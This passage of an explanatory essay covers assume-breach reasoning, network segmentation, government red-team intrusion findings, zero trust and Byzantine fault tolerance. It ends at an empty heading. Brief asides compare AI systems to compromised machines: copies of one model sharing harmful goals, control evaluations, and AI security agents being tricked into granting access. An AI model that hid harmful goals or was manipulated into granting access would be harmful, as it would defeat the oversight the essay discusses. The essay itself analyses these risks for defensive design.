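The NSA's guidance describes a breach as inevitable or likely to have happened already. For a large organisation, a short calculation shows why. If an attacker compromises each of *n* machines with probability *p* in some period, and each machine's fate is independent of the others', then

P(at least one compromised) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of the 5,000 machines on a network independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of compromise, the chance that all of them escape is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore about 99.3 per cent, so assuming a breach hardly distorts any decision. In an office with ten such machines, the chance is only about 1 per cent, and the same assumption would greatly overstate the risk. The chance of at least one compromise passes one half at 693 machines.

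Real machines are not independent, because many run the same software and share its flaws. Suppose the 5,000 machines form 100 groups of 50 identical ones, and an attacker who compromises one machine in a group compromises all of them. The chance of at least one compromise drops to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent, though each compromise now affects 50 machines. Over twelve such periods the chance rises to about 70 per cent. The assumption is therefore safe for large networks that attackers probe for years, but its safety depends heavily on there being many different ways in.

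The calculation supports the claim that *some* machine is compromised, but it gives much weaker support for suspecting *each* machine, as zero trust does. In the first example, any particular laptop is still 99.9 per cent likely to be clean, and learning that there has been a breach somewhere barely changes that. Defenders check every laptop because they don't know which one is compromised and because one more automatic check adds little expense.

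A developer who assumes that one particular AI system has harmful goals is more like someone who suspects a particular laptop. Running 5,000 copies of one model doesn't raise the chance that at least one has harmful goals, because the copies share whatever goals their training produced. The formula fits mistakes and planted instructions better, since these depend partly on what each copy happens to read. In a large enough deployment, it is reasonable to assume that some copy will go wrong for one of those reasons.

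### What a foothold can reach

A designer who assumes an attacker will get in somewhere can still limit where the attacker goes next. Security engineers call moving from one machine to another *lateral movement*, and the barriers against it *segmentation*.

On an undivided network of 1,000 machines, an attacker who controls one can try to attack the other 999. If the designer splits the network into 20 isolated segments of 50, the attacker can reach only 49 others, about 95 per cent fewer. This reduction is the same however likely a break-in is, but the expected benefit grows with that likelihood. Each time an attacker gets a single foothold, segmentation puts 950 machines out of reach. That averages about 940 machines per period if the chance of a foothold is 99 per cent, but fewer than 10, for the same money, if the chance is 1 per cent.

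The example also assumes perfect isolation, which would make most networks useless. The payroll system, for instance, needs data from human resources, and each such connection needs a gateway and a rule that somebody maintains. Segmentation also helps less when the attacker has several footholds. Five footholds in five different segments would let the attacker control or reach 250 machines. Worst of all, an attacker who obtains an administrator's password that works in every segment can get past all the barriers.

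### What official tests have found

Cryptographers can ignore how likely an attack is because they make its chance of success tiny. But official tests of government systems suggest that network defenders have faced attacks with a chance of success close to one.

For its 2018 review, GAO examined reports of cybersecurity tests that the US military had run on selected weapon systems between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational testing in those years had flaws that an adversary could use to compromise their missions. In one case, two testers took an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control of it. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and another made its own message appear on users' screens.

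Defenders often failed to notice the testers. One team worked for several weeks without detection, and another went undiscovered even though it deliberately made its activity easy to detect. When testers forced a system to reboot, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. In another test, the alarm detected the intruders, but the operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red. Programmes also did not always fix the flaws that testers found. One had fixed only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment.

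GAO withheld the number of systems and most other details for security reasons, so "nearly all" can't be turned into a percentage. The weapons were also in development, and their builders still had time to fix them. Some programme officials objected that the testers knew more about the systems than a real enemy would. Test organisations and the NSA replied that this extra information makes up for the testers having less time and money than real enemies. Their reply resembles Shannon's case for assuming that the enemy knows the system. It is persuasive here because most tests lasted only days or weeks, one team had 41 hours, and the testers mostly used simple or moderately advanced methods.

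In 2023 a red team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tested a large civilian federal agency by attacking its network without warning. The team used a known, unpatched flaw in a web server to enter the part of the network that ran the Solaris operating system. It took over that whole part but could not cross into the Windows part because it had no passwords that worked there. Segmentation is supposed to contain attackers in this way, although CISA thought a persistent attacker would probably have found a way across.

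The team then got into the Windows part separately by tricking an employee with an email. On a shared drive, it found a former employee's file of unencrypted passwords. Some were for powerful accounts whose passwords nobody had changed for more than eight years, and the team used them to take control of the entire Windows network. From there it broke into a partner organisation. The agency's identity-management system blocked some common ways of misusing stolen credentials, so the team used accounts not enrolled in it. SecurityWeek reports that five months after the start, CISA told the agency's security staff about the intrusion and learned that they had not noticed it.

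This result came from only one agency, but it was not unusual. CISA (2024) described a second exercise, at a critical infrastructure organisation, where its red team captured a domain controller (a server that manages logins for a network) and an operator's control screen for industrial equipment. CISA (2024) also used 143 assessments from the 2023 fiscal year to work out a typical attack path through organisations with representative weaknesses.

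These tests measure what happens when a competent attacker tries, but not how often one does, because the testers always attack. The control evaluations that Google DeepMind proposes for AI systems have the same limit. For government networks, the personnel records and SolarWinds breaches leave little doubt that capable attackers try. No comparable record yet shows how often AI systems have harmful goals of their own.

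### Where the trust goes

Zero trust is a slightly misleading name, because a network could not work if nothing in it trusted anything else. The design takes trust away from thousands of machines and places much of it in a few components. Rose and colleagues warn that an attacker who takes control of one of these components, the policy administrator, could grant access that the policy forbids. An employee who can edit the policy engine's rules could do similar harm, deliberately or by mistake. If the engine or administrator goes offline, the whole organisation may stop working.

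The engine also depends on the systems that verify people's identities. In some of the SolarWinds intrusions, attackers forged the digital tokens that show other services a user has logged in. An engine that receives a convincing forgery will approve the wrong person. Microsoft analysed the attacks in January 2021 and found that, even in these attacks, excessive permissions and missing restrictions on devices and networks had helped the intruders to progress. It reported that customers with tight limits on access had protected their most important resources. Microsoft sells zero trust products and was itself breached, so it had reasons to draw this conclusion, but the conclusion fits what CISA's red team found two years later.

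Relying on a policy engine somewhat resembles Kerckhoffs's principle, which also concentrates trust in one small part of the system, the key. But a policy engine is much harder to replace than a key, because it is a complicated program that takes in data from across the organisation. Rose and colleagues also worried that automated programs that manage security, including AI, might face weaker identity checks than human administrators, and that an attacker might trick these programs into granting access.

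### Cost, adoption and evidence

The NSA warns that this checking needs robust infrastructure, because decisions a network used to make once per login must now be made, enforced and logged throughout a session. It also warns that administrators may tire of refusing requests by default and "always assuming a breach is occurring". The protection then fades, as it did when operators ignored a permanently red alarm.

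Organisations therefore don't take every precaution the assumption could justify. One could take a database off the network and let people use it only from a terminal wired directly to it, but Rose and colleagues consider this too restrictive in most cases because it could stop people from doing their work. They tell each agency to identify the risks of each activity and decide which to accept. The agency assumes an attacker is present, but still weighs risks in the ordinary way when deciding how much to spend on each system.

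Adoption has been slow even with a presidential order behind it. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reviewed the zero trust plans of 22 civilian agencies. By August 2026, almost two years after the White House deadline, only five had fully addressed the federal guidance that GAO selected. Officials at the others cited reasons including shortages of staff and money. Bracken (2026), in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, adds that 20 of the 22 had fully developed plans, but only 13 had recorded how far zero trust had progressed on all their most important systems. Bracken's headline overstates the finding, since GAO was assessing the agencies' planning. An agency might be better or worse protected than its paperwork indicates.

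The Pentagon has set itself a 2027 deadline for its shift to zero trust. In November 2026 it was still looking for a company to build a prototype of its department-wide identity system. Officials called that system the "critical first layer" of the design, according to Mitchell (2026) in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*. News of a breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's cloud computing platform, followed in early December. Experts told Bernstein (2026), for *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*, that zero trust is a moving target rather than a permanent state.

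It is hard to say how much protection these designs provide. The NSA's guidance states that a full implementation should prevent, detect and contain intrusions significantly faster than older designs, but gives no measurements. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, which Borchert, Howell and colleagues developed with technology companies, is a practical guide to building such systems rather than a study of how many breaches they prevent. Forrester's *Zero Trust Doesn't Mean Zero Breaches* says that the design limits damage but does not stop every attack. As "proof" that it works, Forrester, the firm where Kindervag coined the term, offers one incident, in which attackers compromised a Microsoft support agent and reached only a limited set of customers. Forrester could say only that the agent's access was "likely" limited to current cases.

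A fair test would compare similar organisations with and without zero trust over several years, and count undetected intrusions as well as detected ones. It would also have to allow for attackers who change their methods. In 2020 Rose and colleagues listed attackers' response to zero trust among the gaps in researchers' knowledge. They expected attackers to concentrate on stealing accounts that already had access to what they wanted.

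## Byzantine fault tolerance: assuming a faulty part can do anything

Network defenders assume there is an intruder because they think there probably is one. The engineers who first designed computers to survive Byzantine faults were trying to build a computer that an airliner would need to fly safely, and they had no intruder in mind.

### A target of one in a billion

In the 1970s NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by giving up some of their natural stability. A computer would have to make continual corrections to keep such an aircraft under control. Jets already used computers for jobs such as navigation, but the crew could take over or abandon those jobs if a computer failed. On the new aircraft, a computer failure could cause a crash.

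NASA funded SRI International, a research institute in California, to design a highly reliable aircraft computer. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes the design, whose name is short for Software Implemented Fault Tolerance. The computer's chance of failing had to be below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, for each hour of a ten-hour flight. No test could show that it met this target, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The designers had to prove it mathematically from estimates of how often the parts would fail.

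SIFT's designers estimated that a main processor would fail about once in 10,000 hours, which gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight. SIFT therefore runs each critical calculation on several processors, usually three, and uses the majority result. Each processor can read the others' memory but write only to its own, so a faulty processor can supply bad data but can't overwrite good data elsewhere.

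Voting alone would not meet the target of at most about 1 failure in 100 million flights, because the chance that at least two of three processors fail in the same flight is about 3 × 0.001², or 3 in a million. SIFT's software therefore also identifies the faulty processor and moves its tasks to others, ideally before anything else fails.

Earlier designers had prepared for specific faults, such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1. Newer chips could fail in complicated and subtle ways that nobody could list in full, so Wensley and colleagues made "no assumptions about failure modes". They treated each processor as either working or failed, and a failed processor might do anything.

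Their target, a total risk below one in a billion, gave them another reason to assume that a faulty part could do anything. To show that they had met it, they needed a probability for everything that could bring the system down. If nobody could estimate the probability of some strange behaviour, they could not add it to the total, so the system had to survive it even if it seemed "unrealistically malicious". They would ignore a behaviour only if they could prove it was improbable enough.

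Kerckhoffs and Shannon assumed the worst about the enemy's knowledge because they expected the enemy to learn the system eventually. The SIFT team assumed the worst about faulty parts, without expecting it to happen, because they did not know how likely it was and their reliability target was too strict for them to rely on a guess.

### How one bad clock defeats two good ones

The usual argument for three-way voting, that two working processors will outvote a faulty one, holds only if the two start from the same information, and a single faulty part can prevent that.

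SIFT's designers ran into the problem when synchronizing clocks. Each processor had its own, and they had to stay within about 50 millionths of a second of one another. In the traditional method, each of three clocks regularly reads all three times and sets itself to the middle one. If one clock is wrong, the middle time either comes from a good clock or lies between the times on two good clocks, so it should be safe to use.

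But this argument assumes that the bad clock gives every detector the same time. A clock signals the time with an electrical pulse. If the pulse is badly degraded, two detectors that differ slightly may register it at different moments.

Suppose good clock A reads 102 and good clock B reads 100, in millionths of a second. Clock C is faulty, and A registers its pulse at 104 while B registers it at 98. A has the readings 100, 102 and 104, so it stays at 102. B has 98, 100 and 102, so it stays at 100. If this continues, the two good clocks drift apart until the system fails, even though only C is broken.

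Wensley and colleagues report a proof that no method can work for three clocks if the faulty one may behave arbitrarily. With four clocks, a method can tolerate one faulty clock.

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) extended this result from clocks to any value that processors must agree on. Lamport later recalled that, until then, people had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

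### Three generals and one traitor

Two years later the same researchers retold the problem as a story. In the version by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, divisions of an army surround a city, and their generals can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals may be traitors. A commander sends an order to the other generals, the lieutenants, who need a method that guarantees two things:

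1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

In a computer, the commander might be a sensor, the lieutenants are the processors that use its reading, and a loyal general is a working part. Every message sent arrives, and the receiver can identify the sender and detect when an expected message was never sent. A traitor can put anything in a message.

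Suppose there are three generals. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 now has an order to attack and a report of an order to retreat. Under the second rule, Lieutenant 1 must attack.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 honestly reports the order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before, so he can't tell the two situations apart and must attack here too.

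Likewise, Lieutenant 2 must obey an order to retreat even if Lieutenant 1 reports an order to attack, because the commander might be loyal and Lieutenant 1 might be lying. So if the commander is the traitor and sends them different orders, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats, which breaks the first rule. More messages don't help, because a traitor can keep telling the same lie.

### Why four generals succeed

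With four generals, each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said. Each then has three values, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and follows the majority.

If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, and Lieutenant 3 is a traitor, Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from both the commander and Lieutenant 2, and possibly something else from Lieutenant 3, so the majority is still for attack. The same is true for Lieutenant 2, so the traitor has no effect.

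If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report accurately. Suppose the commander orders the first two to attack and the third to retreat:

| | Order from the commander | Reports from the other two | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 1 | Attack | Attack, retreat | Attack |
| Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Attack, retreat | Attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | Retreat | Attack, attack | Attack |

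All three lieutenants end up with the same set of values, so they make the same decision. If no value had a majority, they could all follow a default rule such as retreating.

If a faulty sensor supplies a wrong value, this method only ensures that every working processor uses the same wrong value. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend several sensors for any important input, as well as several processors.

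The three-general result also sets the limit for larger groups. Suppose someone had a method that let six generals survive two traitors. Three generals could then each play the parts of two of the six. One traitor among the three would account for at most two traitors among the six, so three generals could survive one traitor after all, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any group of up to 3f generals with f traitors. The requirement is therefore

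n ≥ 3f + 1

or four parts to survive one fault, seven to survive two and ten to survive three. Settling for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, does not lower the number.

The four generals need nine messages for each order, three from the commander and six reports between lieutenants. With more traitors, lieutenants must also pass on reports of reports. Handling f traitors takes f + 1 rounds of messages, which other researchers proved to be the minimum. The number of messages rises steeply as f grows, and Lamport and colleagues call the solution "inherently expensive".

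Real processors don't reliably stop when they fail, as Schneider (1984) points out in *Byzantine Generals in Action*. Fault tolerance would be much cheaper if parts suffered only crash faults, in which they stop and do nothing more. Two copies would then survive one failure, since any answer that arrived would be right. Lamport and colleagues accept that designers often assume crash faults to save money, but they think this is not good enough when a system must be extremely reliable.

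### Signatures against broken chips and clever enemies

The generals' problem is hard because a traitor can lie about what another general said. If every general signs messages with signatures nobody can forge, the loyal generals in a group of three can still agree when one is a traitor.

Suppose again that a treacherous commander sends one lieutenant a signed order to attack and the other a signed order to retreat. The lieutenants forward these orders to each other. Each now has two conflicting orders signed by the commander, so both know the commander is the traitor and follow the same default rule. A treacherous lieutenant can't invent an order, because it would lack the commander's signature.

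With signed messages, any number of generals can agree on an order. A system that then votes on its results still needs more working parts than faulty ones, or n ≥ 2f + 1. It therefore needs three processors instead of four to tolerate one fault, and five instead of seven to tolerate two.

How hard a signature must be to forge depends on who or what might try. To guard against random malfunctions, Lamport and colleagues suggest multiplying the message by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by P, a large power of two. A broken processor without the secret number would have only a 1/P chance of producing the right signature, or about 1 in 4 billion if P is 2³².

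An intelligent attacker could defeat this scheme by using simple arithmetic to calculate the secret number from the one that processors hold for checking signatures. A broken chip is very unlikely to do this calculation by accident, but a designer who has to stop an intelligent attacker needs real cryptography.

In later notes on the paper by Pease and colleagues, Lamport complains that most people missed this point. They rejected signatures because cryptographic ones required too much computation, even though they only needed protection against broken hardware, not an enemy. As a result, they used 3f + 1 processors where 2f + 1 would have been enough.

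A designer who uses the simple signatures no longer assumes that a faulty part can do literally anything. The design relies on a random fault almost never producing a valid signature, and that probability doesn't apply to a part with hostile goals and the ability to pursue them. This is a rare case in which the difference between a Byzantine fault and an adversary affects how many computers a designer needs.

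### When the traitors became real

Lamport told the problem as a story about traitorous generals to attract readers. He thought the dining philosophers problem, a well-known computing puzzle, had received more attention than it deserved because it came with a story, and he wanted one for a problem he thought mattered more. He first planned to make the generals Albanian, but made them Byzantine after a colleague pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object.

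The 1982 paper briefly considers a person who takes over a working processor to disrupt the system, but its main subject is malfunctioning components. The aircraft industry was slow to adopt the assumption that a faulty part can do anything. A former Boeing employee told Lamport that the company's airliner designers had known of the problem since 1986, but that those working on military aircraft and the space station in the late 1980s and early 1990s did not understand it. The Boeing 777's cockpit system has full protection against Byzantine faults. Its flight controls have only a weaker scheme resembling signed messages, because their designers discovered the problem late and had too little network capacity left for the full exchange.

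Malicious attackers became a main reason for the assumption in 1999, when Castro and Liskov argued in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that attacks and software errors were both increasingly common and that either could make a computer behave arbitrarily. They wanted to protect online services by running each one on several computers, called replicas. They assumed an attacker who could coordinate all the faulty replicas and slow down both the working replicas and the network.

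The design also depends on whether an attacker can delay messages. A processor on an aircraft can treat a late message as missing, but on the internet a silent computer may be faulty or just slow. Earlier systems that removed silent computers were vulnerable because an attacker could delay the good replicas until the system expelled them.

Castro and Liskov's system needed 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones, even with cryptographic signatures. Because f replicas may never answer, the system must be able to proceed after n − f of the n replicas answer. But the silent ones may just be slow, in which case f of those that answered may be faulty. That leaves n − 2f good answers, which must outnumber the f bad ones, so n must be greater than 3f.

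A request goes through the following steps:

1. The client sends the request to one replica, the *primary*, which gives it a place in the queue and passes it to the others.
2. The replicas exchange two rounds of messages to make sure that they agree on the order of requests, even if the primary is faulty.
3. Each replica carries out the request and sends its answer directly to the client.
4. The client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have sent the same one, since at least one of them must be working correctly.

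If the primary appears to have failed, another replica takes over.

To measure how much replication slows a service, Castro and Liskov built a file-storage service with four replicas. It took 64 seconds to complete a standard set of software development tasks, 26 per cent longer than the 51 seconds the same service took without replication. The paper's main figure is an increase of only 3 per cent over a commercial file system, but that comparison favours the replicated service because the commercial system had to save some changes to disk before replying, while the replicated service relied on its other copies. For an operation that did no work, replication made the response about four times slower.

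This protection covers wrong answers but not leaks. Each replica has to read the data to do its job, so a single hostile replica can pass the data to an outsider, and the other three can't stop the leak by outvoting it. Castro and Liskov left this problem for later work.

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a review with the same title as Castro and Liskov's paper, describes Byzantine fault tolerance as mostly of theoretical interest for a long time after 1982. The reviewer agrees that the technique eventually became important, but doubts that this happened for the reasons Castro and Liskov gave. Blockchains, whose participants often have no reason to trust one another, later became a major use.

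### Byzantine faults in real machines

NASA's *System Agreement Failures*, a collection of cases by the avionics engineer Kevin Driscoll, shows that a malfunction can give different information to different parts of a system, though this might seem too contrived to happen by chance.

The best experimental evidence comes from tests of a chip for TTP/C, a communication network designed for cars with electronic steering and brakes and also used in aerospace. Researchers exposed one chip in a working network to heavy ions from a radioactive source, which randomly flipped bits in its memory. Over many thousands of runs, Byzantine faults caused the whole system to fail several times.

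In most of these faults, the damaged chip sent its messages slightly too early or too late. When a message was early, chips with slightly fast clocks accepted it and chips with slightly slow clocks rejected it. The network's rules then stopped the two groups from communicating. A safeguard made chips in the smaller group shut down, but this didn't help if the faulty chip was in the larger group or kept rejoining. In some runs, the faulty chip continued to divide the remaining chips until the network failed.

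Radiation has no intent, but it still caused the behaviour of a treacherous commander. Later versions of the chip had better protection against flipped bits. The experiment can't show how often such faults occur in normal use, because the researchers deliberately caused far more errors than a car or aircraft would experience.

A case outside the laboratory occurred on 13 May 2008, while a space shuttle was being fuelled for a mission. One of the shuttle's four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the rest, and engineers had to stop the countdown. By the end of troubleshooting, all four disagreed. The cause was a cracked diode in a unit that sent data to the computers, which were not themselves faulty. The crack shortened some of the electrical signals, and the computers' receivers differed in how short a signal they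 could detect.

Four computers were enough to tolerate this fault, according to NASA, but their software did not handle the disagreement correctly. The 3f + 1 parts are necessary, but they also have to exchange what they have received in the right way.

Byzantine failures have also occurred in airliners. Engineers disclosed in 2003 that a series of them in the digital controls of a major fly-by-wire airliner, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, had almost led to the grounding of the whole type.

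### Does the Taipei landing count?

On 14 June 2020 a China Airlines Airbus A330 with 87 people on board landed at Songshan Airport in Taipei. As it touched down, all three of its primary flight control computers shut down at almost the same time. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, reverse thrust and automatic brakes. The pilots braked manually and stopped about nine metres before the end of the runway, and nobody was hurt.

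The Aviation Safety Network (ASN) summarises the Taiwanese investigators' findings. Each flight control computer had two channels, one to calculate commands and one to check them, and would shut down if their results differed too much. At touchdown, the first computer's channels were unusually far out of step while the pilot was moving the rudder pedals. Their rudder commands differed by more than the limit, and the computer shut down. Control passed to the second computer and then to the third, whose channels were also badly out of step, and both shut down as well.

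Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, argues that this was the Byzantine generals problem and that Lamport's solution would have avoided it. The second claim is plausible, because if the two channels had first agreed on a pedal position, they would have been much less likely to disagree about the rudder.

It is less clear whether the event was a Byzantine *fault*. A Byzantine fault requires a faulty part, and the findings do not identify one. The pedals were working, but the channels read them at different moments while they were moving. Lamport and colleagues described this hazard in 1982, giving the example of two processors that read a working clock just as it advances and get different times. They wanted working processors to agree in this situation too. The Taipei landing is therefore best described as a failure of agreement without a Byzantine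 fault in the strict sense, although Byzantine methods can prevent such failures.

*Byzantine Generals Attack an Airbus A320* (Daniels, 2024) tentatively identifies another variant of the problem in an incident where one engine's thrust reverser stayed open as the pilots abandoned a landing. The aircraft veered left and took off just before reaching the runway's edge.

The A330's software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights with no other known case like the one at Taipei. One event is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but it supports the SIFT team's view that testing can't rule out such rare failures.

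### Choosing f

Byzantine fault tolerance assumes the worst about what a faulty part will do, but makes a much milder assumption about how many parts are faulty, which is that there are at most f. If more than f parts fail, the guarantee no longer holds. Designers therefore have to choose f based on how likely it is that several parts will fail.

SIFT's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance that a processor fails during a flight shows how this works. Suppose that processors fail independently and nobody can replace one in the air. For a simple Byzantine system without signatures, the figures are:

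| f | n | Messages per order | Chance that more than f processors fail in a flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | About 6 in 1 million |
| 2 | 7 | 156 | About 3.5 in 100 million |
| 3 | 10 | 3,609 | About 2 in 10 billion |

SIFT's target was a failure probability of about 1 in 100 million per flight, so only the last row meets it. SIFT avoided needing ten processors by taking faulty ones out of use during the flight, and Wensley and colleagues calculated the reliability of a version with only five. Designers can also reduce the number of messages by combining them.

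Castro and Liskov chose f = 1 for their service, meaning it could tolerate one faulty replica out of four, and expected this to be enough for most uses. Whether it is enough depends on how likely two or more replicas are to be faulty at once, which they did not estimate. If an attacker has a good chance of taking over two of the four, the service is unsafe however well the method handles a single faulty replica.

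The figures in the table also depend on duplicate parts failing independently. Driscoll, Hall and Schweiker (2013), in *Application Agreement and Integration Services*, trace the idea of reliability through duplication to John von Neumann, and note that it has always relied on faults affecting each copy separately. The copies should share nothing except the means of communication. Wensley and colleagues assumed that hardware faults in different SIFT processors were unrelated, citing the physical separation between units.

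If a single cause could disable every processor on one flight in a million, the risk in the last two rows would rise to about one in a million, and adding processors would not reduce it. Engineers call the failure of several components from a single cause a common-mode failure. The Taipei aircraft had three flight control computers, but the same conditions shut down all of them.

Failures are harder to keep independent when there is an attacker, who can use one stolen password or software flaw on every machine that shares it. Castro and Liskov recommended that each replica have a different administrator and password, and run different versions of the service and the operating system. Their experiment, which measured speed rather than security, used four identical computers with the same operating system. An attacker who found a flaw in that system could have taken over all four. Copies of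 one AI model would similarly share any harmful goals.

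## When the worst-case fault assumption makes a system less reliable

Surviving one Byzantine fault takes four parts, twice as many as a designer would need if parts only crashed. The extra parts cost money, use power and add risk, because each of them can fail too. In 1992 David Powell, of the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, worked out when that added risk outweighs the protection. *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004) restates the analysis and describes several computers whose designers had faced the choice.

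### From crashes to arbitrary failures

Powell ranks assumptions about failure by how much misbehaviour they allow. The strictest is that a part never fails, and the next is that it fails only by crashing. Looser assumptions allow a part to skip some messages, or to send them too early or too late. The most permissive allows anything, in both the timing and the content of messages. A slightly stricter assumption allows anything except disguising a message's origin, which signatures are meant to prevent.

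Each assumption allows every behaviour that the stricter ones allow, and more, so it holds at least as often as they do. Powell measures this by assumption coverage, which Freiling and Armknecht explain in *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage* as the probability that an assumption about how a component fails proves true, given that the component has failed. The assumption that parts never fail has a coverage of zero, because any failure contradicts it, while the arbitrary assumption has a coverage of one, because no behaviour can contradict it. The crash assumption falls in between. If 99 of every 100 failures are clean stops, its coverage is 0.99.

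A proof that a system works is only as good as the assumption behind it. Powell expresses this as

Pr(system works) ≈ Pr(system works, given the assumption) × Pr(assumption holds)

The full equation also has a small term for cases where the assumption is false and the system still works, but a designer can't rely on those. The last factor is higher than the coverage because it applies to the whole mission, and the crash assumption can't be wrong until something fails.

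A more permissive assumption raises the last factor. It usually also requires more parts, which can lower the first.

### Two units against four

In Powell's example, each unit fails on average once in five years and a mission lasts 10 hours. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so the chance that a given unit fails during a mission is

q ≈ 10 ÷ 43,800 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁴

or about 1 in 4,400.

A system of four units can survive one arbitrary fault, but it fails if any two units fail. There are six possible pairs, so the probability of system failure is about 6q², where q is the probability that a given unit fails, or 3 in 10 million.

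Two units are enough if the designer assumes crashes. This system fails if both units fail, with probability q². It also fails if either unit does something other than stop, because the remaining unit can't outvote it. The total is about

q² + 2q(1 − *p*)

The two-unit system is more reliable when this is less than 6q², which happens when

*p* > 1 − 2.5q ≈ 99.94 per cent

In other words, at most about 1 failure in 1,750 can be something other than a clean stop. The table shows how much this fraction matters, and includes larger systems that survive two faults.

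| Design | Failures per 10 million missions if *p* = 99% | If *p* = 99.99% | If *p* = 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, no protection | 2,300 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| Two units, crashes only | 46 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Four units, any one fault | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Three units, crashes only | 68 | 0.68 | 0.007 |
| Seven units, any two faults | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The four-unit system is about 15 times as reliable as the two-unit one when *p* is 99 per cent, but when *p* is 99.99 per cent the two-unit system is about three times as reliable as the four-unit one, with half the hardware. At the lower coverage, adding a third unit to the crash-only design makes it less reliable, because the third unit could also give wrong answers.

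Powell published the results as a graph of unreliability against coverage, with a vertical scale from 10⁻² down to 10⁻¹¹. The approximate formulas fit that range, and their lowest value is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, at the graph's right-hand edge. The model behind the curves assumes that units fail at a constant rate and that a fraction *p* of the failures are crashes. Solving it exactly, which is a stricter check, changes the break-even coverage by less than one part in a million.

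Powell concludes that permissive models have higher coverage but "not necessarily higher dependability". The analysis slightly understates the dependability of the crash-only design, because it treats every other kind of failure as fatal even though some wrong outputs do no harm. It also treats failures as independent.

Engineers can raise *p* as well as estimate it. GUARDS, a 1990s computer architecture for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion, used two to four channels depending on the fault assumption. It used four if a faulty channel could do anything, three if a keyed checksum authenticated the messages, and two if each channel checked itself and shut down when it found an error. Delta-4, an earlier system for factories, used different assumptions for different parts. Its main computers could fail arbitrarily, but each connected to the network through a self-checking controller,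 which the designers assumed could fail only by crashing.

### Who can show that p is high enough?

Powell's result helps a designer who knows *p*. But Lala and Harper argued in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (1994) that nobody can show that *p* is high enough for the most critical systems.

If the computer may fail once in a billion hours and each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, the same figures as for SIFT, then at most about 1 fault in 100,000 may defeat the protection. The traditional method is to list the likely ways a channel can fail, predict the effects and prepare a remedy for each. A sceptical regulator would want proof that fewer than 1 in 100,000 faults fall outside the list. Lala and Harper considered this tedious and extremely expensive at best.

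A regulator can check the requirements for Byzantine tolerance much more easily. They concern the number of separate channels and how those channels connect, synchronize and exchange messages. Critical systems typically had three or four channels already, so Lala and Harper thought meeting the requirements took only a modest rearrangement. Both worked at the Draper Laboratory, which built computers of this kind, so they had an interest in the conclusion.

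Still, the table supports them. A designer who knows only that *p* lies somewhere between 99 and 99.99 per cent can't tell whether the two-unit system will fail 46 times in 10 million missions or once. The four-unit system will fail about three times either way. Here the worst-case assumption makes the system slightly less reliable if *p* is at the top of that range and much more reliable if it is at the bottom.

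### Failures that hit every copy

That advantage depends on the units failing separately. Lala and Harper describe how designers arrange this for random hardware faults. Each channel gets its own power supply and clock, and electrical isolation stops a short circuit from spreading. On aircraft the channels may also sit in different equipment bays.

By 1994 this had worked so well that common-mode failures, in which a single cause disables several copies, had become the dominant cause of failure in correctly designed Byzantine-resilient computers. Reducing the risk from independent faults increases the share of the remaining risk that comes from common ones. In Powell's four-unit system, where each unit fails with probability q, independent failures defeat the system with probability 6q². If a fraction *b* of each unit's failures come from a cause that disables all four units, that cause defeats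 the system with probability *b*q. The two risks are equal when *b* = 6q, or about 0.14 per cent. For the seven-unit system, they are equal when only about 1 failure in 550,000 has a shared cause.

Lightning, radio interference, heat, salt water and design mistakes can make several copies fail at once. Four copies of a faulty program, for example, will all produce the same wrong answer, so voting won't detect the error. Lala and Harper found no single theory for dealing with such failures, and no mature way to predict how often they happen. They recommended three layers of defence: avoiding mistakes during design, removing them through testing, and recovering from them in operation. If each layer caught 99 per cent of the faults that reached it, only one in a million would get past all three. They admitted that this estimate was not rigorous. It also relies on another independence assumption,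 that a fault missed by one layer is no more likely to be missed by the next.

Lala and Harper excluded deliberate faults, such as Trojan horses, from their analysis of common causes because security was often not a requirement for the systems they had in mind.

A designer also has to decide what happens when more goes wrong than the design allows for. Kopetz (2004) recommends a "never-give-up" strategy that takes over once the fault assumptions no longer hold. The space shuttle had a similar fallback. Its four main computers ran the same software, and a fifth computer with identical hardware ran a separately written program that could bring the shuttle home if a software error disabled the other four.

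### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

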